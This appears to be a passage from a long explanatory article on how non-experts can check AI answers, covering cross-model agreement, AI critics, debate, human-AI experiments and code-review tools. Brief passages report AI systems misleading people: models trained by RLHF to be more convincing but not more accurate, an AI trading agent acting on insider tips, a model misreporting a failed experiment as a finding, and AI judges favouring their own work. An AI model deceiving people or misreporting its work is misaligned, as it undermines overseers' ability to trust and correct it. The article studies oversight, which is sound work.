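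Asking one model the same question repeatedly is no substitute for asking different models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 samples per question. In one set of results on graduate-level science, the model gave largely the same answer each time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. In a smaller check, three Claude models shared some confident mistakes with models from another company, more often than chance would explain.

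### What mixing models changes

Mixing models helps if they have different gaps in their knowledge. Zhang and colleagues reran the discussion method from 2023 with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B taking turns at random. The mixed discussion averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% for Llama-3.1-70B when each discussed only with copies of itself. But GPT-4o-mini did slightly better, averaging 77.0%, when it reasoned step by step on its own.

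Mixed teams seem better at correcting early mistakes. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, they overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of copies overturned 43%. But weak members harmed the teams that Wynn and colleagues studied. A different model is useful if it has knowledge the others lack, but a much weaker one may mostly add mistakes.

Choosing models for their differences also makes votes slightly safer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, usually by about one question in a hundred or less. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, wrong answers fell by 4.3 per hundred and right answers by 1.2, while questions with no majority rose by 5.5. That is a good trade for a reader, who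 gets a warning when there is no majority but not when the majority is wrong.

The gains look smaller among newer models. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims by combining several models. Adding GPT-5.5 raised its score on a development set from 93.5 to 95.6. Adding Claude Fable 5 then raised it to 96.2, a gain of about two pairs of claims out of 352. The researchers suggest that stronger models make more similar errors, although a system at 95.6 also has little room to improve.

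### When several AIs agree

Suppose the council's report comes from a system that is right on 80% of two-option questions. The council asks a second, equally good system, and half of each system's errors are on questions that mislead both. If the second system agrees, the chance that the report is right rises from 80% to 86%, but if it disagrees, the chance falls to 50%. Disagreement is therefore much more informative, and it would occur about 18% of the time.

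*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports the same asymmetry from practical work on translating software into another programming language. The developers had unknowingly accepted a faulty translation, and they discovered it only because they tried a second model to save money and its result differed on one piece of the program. Measuring disagreement can also take little compute. The method in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs a second model once over the first model's answer, without having it write its own. This predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did, and on knowledge questions the second model didn't need to be stronger.

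Agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is right if the models answered separately, come from different companies and used different sources. Two reports that rely on the same study of lead in drinking water provide little more evidence than one. Agreement is also stronger evidence when the question has many possible answers. If the only options are "now" and "over ten years", two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. If both work out from different records that the town has 4,310 lead pipes, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

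Agreement after a discussion is harder to interpret than agreement beforehand, because the models may have copied one another. A council member shown a unanimous answer should ask how the models voted before they saw each other's work. A product that shows several models' answers side by side at least keeps that information.

The council could also decide in advance how much agreement to require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 models to choose thresholds for cases where a false approval and a false rejection are not equally harmful. Since a missed danger could harm the council more than a false alarm, the council might treat a single dissenting report as a reason to investigate.

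## Experiments with non-experts checking AI answers with AI help

If two AI reports on the town's lead pipes disagree, the council member who investigates will probably use AI. She might question a chat assistant, request a critique of each report, or ask a model what to look up. The first experiments on this kind of help were encouraging. Later experiments made stricter comparisons, and in most of them non-experts did little or no better than if they had accepted the AI's answer.

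### A chat assistant that was often wrong

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues gave small groups of non-experts multiple-choice questions and a chat assistant that made frequent mistakes. Some questions came from practice exams in specialised subjects. Others were about short stories of around 5,000 words, and people had five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
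|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined answer of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |

These results come from only eight people. The researchers left out one person from each group of five, because that person had done better alone than the model.

Help from the model also made people overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. The group's combined answer reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

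Participants found it useful to ask for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. One wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". They also asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the assistant was consistent. For the stories, they asked for quotes and then looked for them in the text.

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the transcripts and found a less favourable explanation for the exam results. People sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The longer conversations may reflect harder questions, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the assistant's.

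A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could explain the whole gain. With four options, someone who scores 57% probably knows about 43% of the answers and guesses the rest. Suppose they answer those themselves and copy the model on the remaining 57%, where it is right 57% of the time. They would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 76%, and the actual figure was 75%. (This is slightly generous, because the questions people can't answer are probably harder for the model too.)

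This strategy doesn't require people to tell good AI answers from bad ones, and it stops helping once the model knows everything they know. A council member who knows no water chemistry would just be accepting the report's claims about it.

The strategy can't explain the results on the story questions, because nobody knew the plots in advance. People beat the model's best score on those questions by ten points, probably because they could check its quotes against the text.

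### Critics that point out flaws

A critique gives a reader something more specific to check than an answer does. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. Reviewers looked for faults in the summaries, alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had hidden on purpose. With the critiques, reviewers found 45% of these flaws instead of 27%, and took only slightly longer.

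Reviewers don't seem to have achieved this by accepting every complaint the model made. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the reviewers' complaints valid when the reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't. Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reports a similar experiment on computer programs.

In this 2024 work, AI critics caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than paid reviewers did on their own, although the reviewers typically spent 50 minutes on a task. The reviewers made fewer comments than the critics and sometimes didn't know enough about the subject of the program. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) summarize this research in *Human-AI Complementarity* and note that people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

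That would disappoint researchers who want people to keep a check on the critic. The council might not mind, since it wants to find the faults by any means. But it would still have to decide which of the critic's complaints were valid. Reviewers of a summary can do that by reading the original passage, while a complaint about the pipe report might concern a study that the council can't interpret.

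### Twenty minutes of research

The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues is closer to the council's situation, because participants saw the AI's answer and then tried to check it. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language.

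For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and gave a new estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

Participants with this guidance got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. GPT-4 got 75% right, so the participants would have scored slightly higher by copying its answer every time. At 20 minutes a question, they did about 1,700 hours of research in total.

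The guidance was often poor. Experts reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it had answered wrongly, and thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even a good suggestion could take a long time to follow up. One participant, stuck on a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

On average, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI, and took this as a sign that it was right.

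Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and research never casts doubt on a right answer. If research would expose four in five wrong answers, finding nothing should raise a reader's confidence from 75% to 94%. If it would expose only one in five, confidence should rise to just 79%. A small rise in confidence is therefore reasonable even when the answer turns out to be wrong. The participants' research was somewhat informative, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong, but they rarely learned enough from it to overrule GPT-4.

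A common suggestion is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people working with AI did worse if they saw its answer before trying the problem themselves. Recchia and colleagues' participants did give an estimate first, but most had nothing to base it on. Judging first probably works better for people who know something about the subject. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study, for example, judged each claim before seeing an AI checker's verdict, and usually kept their judgement when they were right and the checker was wrong.

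### Giving up "I don't know"

"We don't know" may be the best answer to whether a treatment will work in this town's water, because it would lead the council to run tests. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people rarely say they don't know once an AI has offered an answer.

Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. The researchers chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In some groups they earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

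| How the AI's answer appeared | Payment for accuracy | Declined to answer: without AI, with AI | Answered correctly: without AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

In another of the experiments, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 when there was no payment.

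Participants couldn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, so believing the AI wasn't foolish. Trusting an AI that was usually right about films would have raised their scores. But accuracy fell well below what people managed alone, so some participants must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

Payment made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they were still less accurate than people without AI. Based on the results for advice on request, people with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions under the payment rules, compared with 3 cents for people without it. Declining every question would have cost nothing. Larger stakes might have more effect, since a council making an expensive decision has a stronger reason to be careful than someone who could lose a few cents.

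In these experiments the AI was wrong by accident, but training can also make wrong answers harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer from models before and after RLHF. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about stories and by 18% on programming problems.

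### Help that passes on the AI's mistakes

Help can leave people's overall accuracy almost unchanged while making them much worse at catching an AI's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found this pattern in 35,613 judgements by 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions were about AI safety, such as whether an AI system's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of help, and three with another. The researchers used the most common answer in each group as that group's answer.

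One kind of help was a set of candidate answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked its three most likely answers and gave a short reason for each. People saw them in random order, without the ranking or the model's confidence, because the researchers didn't want to steer people towards the top-ranked answer.

The other kind, iterative subtask delegation, resembles factored cognition, except that the person can see the whole question. Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks and answered each one several times, using the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the person could edit, and left the others for the person to answer. It then either split the unresolved subtasks further or combined everything into a final answer for the person to review.

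| Questions | People without help | People with help |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate answers from Sonnet** | | |
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| **Subtask delegation with Gemini** | | |
| All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini right | about 78% | about 89% |
| Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The approximate figures are estimates based on the study's other results. With help, people gave the right answer more often when the model was right and less often when it was wrong. Because the models were right on nearly two-thirds of the questions, the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

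In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, and told its manager that it had considered the tips when deciding. According to the answer key, this message was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tips. All three people without help agreed. All three who saw the candidate answers chose Sonnet's top answer, "deceptive". They were less confident than the people without help, so they seem to have followed the model despite doubting it.

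Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer to a question about deception was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of the people who chose from the list chose correctly. They couldn't see the ranking, so the reasons Sonnet gave for its top answer probably persuaded them.

Subtask delegation often left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Delegation could also lead to worse answers than Gemini gave alone. On a question about a Danish film director, Gemini alone named the right person, but three people who worked through its subtasks each started from a different fact it had filled in, and each named a different wrong director.

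In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version of the method didn't help people detect deception at all. The model could leave out the questions that mattered. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, it would create subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI system was behaving suspiciously. The method raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories, though the researchers tried it on only a few of these questions.

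Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't prove that the help caused the changes. They collected the judgements with and without help in separate studies, and can't show that they assigned people to these at random. On some factual questions, the benchmark models could search the web, while the models that helped people could not. This may explain part of the largest loss, a 26-point drop on one set of factual questions. But Jain and colleagues tested different kinds of help side by side, with separate groups of people, and some kinds also made people's judgements worse when the AI was wrong.

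### The unused gain from combining people and models

The loss matters because people and models make different mistakes. On 12.7% of Shi and colleagues' questions, people without help were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone. Pairing either model with people also had more potential than pairing Sonnet with Gemini, because the two models' errors were more alike.

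AI help reduces this potential. When people saw Sonnet's candidate answers, they could correct Sonnet on only about 7% of all questions.

Even when people answer without AI help, it is hard to know when to believe them over the model. Shi and colleagues tested many rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's, mostly by comparing confidence, on 260 combinations of questions, models and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever was better. Such rules fail when a model is confidently wrong. For example, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly.

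Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and worsen them when the AI was better.

Jain and colleagues successfully combined human and AI judgments on a narrower task, checking single sentences from an AI model's replies. Their AI checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for a typical person. They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much its verdicts agreed. People then judged only the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy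 to 89.3%.

With the most useful kind of help, this rose to 91.3%, so the combination removed nearly a third of the checker's errors. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using results on the same sentences. The approach worked because the checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and people did better than the checker on the sentences where its confidence was low.

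### Evidence without a verdict

The most useful kind of help was evidence without the AI's conclusion. Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of their assistant, including one that showed people search results and quotes from websites but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. On the 280 hard sentences, this version raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

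Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the checker was right, but made people clearly less accurate than they were without help when the checker was wrong. People over-relied on the checker even though the instructions warned in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could be misleading, and described its verdict as a prediction that could be incorrect.

Jain and colleagues suggest that when the AI draws the wrong conclusion, the evidence it quotes may still be sound, and someone who sees only the quotes can then draw the right conclusion. This explanation also fits Bowman and colleagues' story questions, where people checked the model's quotes against the text.

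The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. The council member is more like the beginners, since she may check only one such report a year.

Before reading the recommendation, she could ask an AI system for the passages in the cited studies that describe how acidic each town's water was and what happened to lead levels. If the quotes are genuine, she can compare the towns herself. But the AI would still choose the passages, so she might never learn about the two towns where the treatment failed. Quotes also help her more in checking whether one sentence is accurate than in judging whether a ten-year plan is safe.

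### Arguments for both sides

Another way to avoid steering people is to show them arguments for each answer. This gave much of the benefit of a full debate when an AI model was the judge, but the results with people are weaker.

In one version of Jain and colleagues' experiment, people saw two write-ups by the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They did about as well as people without help, whether the checker was right or wrong. The second write-up seems to have prevented the over-reliance that a single write-up caused, but it also removed the benefit. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored both write-ups. People who saw only the evidence did significantly better.

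Before their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues ran a similar one in which 192 people chatted freely with GPT-3.5 about difficult two-option questions. Half of them also saw AI-written arguments for both answers. People who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so the arguments at best made people about as accurate as they would have been if they had simply accepted its answers.

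According to Jain and colleagues, earlier research found that explanations for both sides reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI is usually right, the harm from the second effect can outweigh the benefit of the first, as it can with debate.

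## Observations of tools and workplaces

Several products now use parts of these methods, and many people check AI output at work. Companies have published a lot about how often people use these products, but very little about whether users catch more errors with them.

### Research assistants and what they show

| Tool | Closest method | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | Factored cognition | A table of papers, with details taken from each and the quotes that support them |
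| Google's AI co-scientist | Debate, with an AI judge | A ranked list of hypotheses and a summary of the research area |
| Assistants with a built-in critic | An AI critic | Usually only the revised report |
| Assistants that compare models | Voting without discussion | Several answers side by side, sometimes with a summary of the differences |
| OpenAI's code reviewer | An AI critic | Comments on a proposed change to a program |

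Elicit, which grew out of Ought, splits a literature review into finding papers, screening them and extracting details from each. It shows a quote from the paper beside each answer, so a user can check a detail without reading the whole paper. But a similar combination of answer and quote led to over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Evaluations of Elicit have mostly measured its accuracy by comparing its searches and extracted data with those of human reviewers. There seems to be no published test of whether its users catch more errors.

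Google's co-scientist, announced in 2025, takes a research goal from a scientist. AI agents then propose hypotheses, criticise them and enter them in a tournament. An AI model judges simulated debates about which of two hypotheses is better, and each result changes their ratings, as in chess. Google's main evidence is that experts liked the proposals and that some held up in the laboratory, including proposed drugs that slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. This shows that the system can produce good ideas, but not that the debates identified them or that scientists got better at spotting bad ones.

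When an assistant has a built-in critic, the user often can't see what the critic objected to or which objections the writer ignored. Academic peer review is more open. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. King and Worthington also found that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Two earlier comparisons had conflicting results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 medical articles. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

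A good review is useful to an editor who knows the field, but editors who read one may not accept fewer flawed papers. The council member would find it even harder than an editor would to tell which criticisms matter.

### An automated code reviewer

The best-documented AI critic in regular use checks computer code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model to review proposed changes to a program. The model can read the rest of the program and run code. It reviews every proposed change inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

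Programmers changed the code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. So programmers find the comments useful, but a code change doesn't prove that the comment was right. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggle to assess a comment on someone else's code. Several times, Trębacz had thought a comment on a change was wrong, and found out only after an hour's work that it was right.

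OpenAI deliberately lets the reviewer miss some problems so that it raises fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. If a comment is right with probability *P*, the expected benefit of showing it is

*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F*,

where *S* is the cost of the problem it would prevent, *V* the cost of checking the comment, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a comment has an even chance of being right and would save two hours if it is, while a false alarm costs 15 minutes. If checking takes 15 minutes, showing the comment saves 37.5 minutes on average. If checking takes an hour, showing it loses 7.5 minutes.

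A council member could need days to check a criticism of the pipe report. She may still want to see it, because she has much more at stake than two hours, but a critic tuned for programmers would not suit her. She should also be wary of a review that reports no errors, since a critic that leaves out uncertain criticisms will miss some errors.

The reviewer and the system that writes OpenAI's code use the same underlying model, so they may have the same blind spots. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by AI. Programmers act on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. In a test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code. Trębacz and colleagues consider it about equally effective on both kinds of code. The gaps are small, but they are in the direction one would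 expect if a model were worse at checking its own work.

Trębacz and colleagues report the most important kind of result, that fewer changes later needed bug fixes. But they give no figure or comparison group, and other improvements at the company could have had the same effect. They also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee, and Trębacz said in the talk that people had already begun to do so.

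According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, its AI reviewer accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site. Atlassian evaluated its own AI reviewer for a year across more than 1,900 code repositories, and reports that development sped up by 30.8% and that people wrote 35.6% fewer review comments. People may have commented less because the AI had already raised the same points, or because they were reading less carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code grew while human review comments per line fell.

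### Whether this is scalable oversight

Trębacz calls the code reviewer "scalable oversight in practice". But *Comprehension Audits*, published almost a year later in October 2026, says there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Both claims can be true because they use the term differently. Trębacz means any way of helping people verify code as fast as AI produces it. *Comprehension Audits* discusses protocols like those Kenton and colleagues tested, in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger system. OpenAI's reviewer has no opponent to answer its criticisms, and no theorem gives conditions under which its verdict should be right. The programmer who reads its comments can also usually understand the code and run tests. In addition, *Comprehension Audits* can count only documented cases, and labs don't publish everything they do.

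The narrower meaning is the relevant one for the council. The code reviewer shows that experts will use AI criticism when they can test it, but this is little evidence about people who can't.

That difference may be shrinking, though. *Comprehension Audits* argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece is too hard for an expert to understand. It quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An expert who has stopped reading the code has to trust the reviewer, much as the council member does.

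### How people use a chance to check

Some tools require users to approve the AI's work before it continues. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built one called CoSLR for systematic literature reviews. Users have to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report, but they can approve each with a single click.

In late 2025, 63 people, mostly students and researchers with a background in software engineering, tried CoSLR for about 15 minutes each. They rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a five-point scale, 22 people (35%) gave a four or five, another 22 gave a three, and 19 gave a one or two. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust it more, but the link was fairly weak. About 70% said they wanted more chances to intervene by hand.

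Islam and colleagues recorded attitudes after a short trial and didn't observe whether anyone skipped a check. They note that some participants may have taken the question to mean checking beyond the required approvals. They also didn't measure how accurate CoSLR's reports were, so we can't tell whether 35% is too many. They suggest that approval should take more effort where errors matter most, for example by making users open a cited source. This seems sensible, but they didn't test it in this study.

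Interviews give a better idea of why people skip checks. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI (four undergraduates, four graduate students and four working professionals). They checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been right before. Several kept prompting and approving steps but checked only whether the final result seemed to work. Some skipped checks on purpose, while others realized they had skipped them only when something went wrong. One described being "snapped" out of it after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

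Interviews with twelve people can't show how common this is, but Dissanayake and colleagues followed them with an experiment on 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant worked with an AI agent on six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

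Participants missed 43 of these 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of the 43 cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one where the automatic checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small and come from a few people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Participants also did better in the second half of the experiment, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, though practice could explain that too. The council would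 rarely get such feedback, because it may take years to find out whether a recommendation about lead pipes was right.

### Managers who check one AI with another

Some managers use a second AI system to check the output of the first. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% had based a major decision on AI output that they later found to be wrong or misleading. Some reported financial losses or damage to their reputation as a result.

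The 56% is the share of managers who reported at least one such mistake, not the share of decisions that went wrong. If each decision based on AI had an 8% chance of going wrong in this way, a manager who had made ten of them would have a 57% chance of at least one bad one. At 2% per decision, it would take about 40 decisions to reach a similar figure. The survey also doesn't show that cross-checking caused these mistakes, or how many it prevented.

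Databox, which sells business analytics software, tested whether people could find the errors in a flawed analysis. Only 5% caught all of them, and 14% reported an error that wasn't there. The company has an interest in finding that people need better tools, and catching every error is a demanding standard, but a test like this is more informative than asking people whether they check.

### AI checkers that prefer their own work

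The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. Staff graded the output against the standards they apply to human employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65% in October 2026. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement.

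One of their mistakes would have been hard to catch by checking claims one at a time. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too small a budget for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. A fact-checker would have confirmed the 22% figure, but a reader could see the mistake only by asking why those runs failed.

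In a second test in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch's staff set the standard, so some of the disagreement between the models and the staff may be about house style, but the result is still a reason to doubt that an AI system can choose well between its own report and an expert's.

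Suppose the system that wrote the pipe report also compares it with a memo by the town's engineer. The council initially thinks each is equally likely to be better. Suppose also that the system picks its own report 90% of the time when the report is better and 70% of the time when the memo is better. If it picks its own report, the chance that the report is better rises only from 50% to 56%. If it picks the memo, the chance that the memo is better rises from 50% to 75%. The council should therefore give more weight to a system's choice when it prefers someone else's work to its own.

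The strength of this bias seems to depend on the task. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce models' preference for their own work and could increase it. But in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), AI judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

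A checker from another company should at least avoid the most direct form of the bias. Asking for specific faults instead of an overall verdict also helps. OpenAI's reviewer finds bugs in code written by the same model, and a programmer can test each one without trusting the model's overall opinion of the code.

### Proposals for public tools

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out five ideas for tools that would help readers of any text. Some already exist as early prototypes. Two would suit the council best. "Rhetoric highlighting" would mark sentences that are misleading or misrepresent the work they cite, with a short explanation. "Provenance tracing" would let a reader follow any claim back through its citations to the original data. A council with two reports could then see whether both relied on the same study.

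The other three are less specific to one report. One would extend the social network X's community notes to the rest of the internet. These notes add context to a post when readers from across the political spectrum find the note helpful. Another would track how often public figures' past claims and predictions held up, and the last would test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation.

Forethought estimates that marking up everything a person reads in an hour, about 30 pages, might take five model calls per sentence and 3 million tokens in total (the word fragments that AI companies charge for). It puts the cost at a dollar or more, and possibly hundreds of dollars with some models. That is too much for casual reading but cheap for a forty-page report that a town will use to decide how to spend millions.

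Forethought expects adoption and trust to be harder problems than the technology. People have to want the tools, and to trust good versions more than distorted ones. Accuracy could also be a problem, because most of these tools would rely on AI models to split up text and judge claims, which today's fact-checkers still often get wrong. A note that readers of all parties find helpful can also be false if they share a misconception.

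*Comprehension Audits* proposes that an independent auditor pick a piece of an AI lab's work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. No lab has adopted this, but a council could try a simple version by asking whoever presents the pipe report to explain, without notes from a chatbot, why ten years is safe. This would test whether the presenter understands the report, though not whether the report is right.

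### Errors that nobody counts

Usage data record what a tool flagged and what people did about it, but not the errors that everyone missed. Suppose a code reviewer leaves 1,000 comments and 527 lead people to fix real bugs. The usage data would be the same whether the code had 600 bugs, of which the reviewer helped catch 88%, or 5,000, of which it helped catch 11%.

Surveys have a similar gap, because managers can only report the bad decisions they found out about. People are also poor judges of how much an AI system has influenced them. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study by Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a farming programme. Each of five decisions had two reasonable options, and the researchers secretly chose at random which one the agent would favour. The analysts followed the agent on almost all of the decisions they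 made. Afterwards, about half of those surveyed said the final recommendation was more their own idea than the AI's. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were reasonable, but a survey asking these analysts whether they had used their own judgement would have been misleading.

Researchers could test whether a tool helps by planting known errors in reports that people use at work, giving the tool to a random half of the readers, and counting the errors each group catches. They would also need to count the correct claims that readers wrongly reject. Huang and colleagues hid errors in this way to test specialists, and a software company could do the same with bugs it has already fixed. Policy reports would be harder to test because someone would first have to know what a correct report looks like, but researchers could start with errors such as a misread table or a missing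 study.
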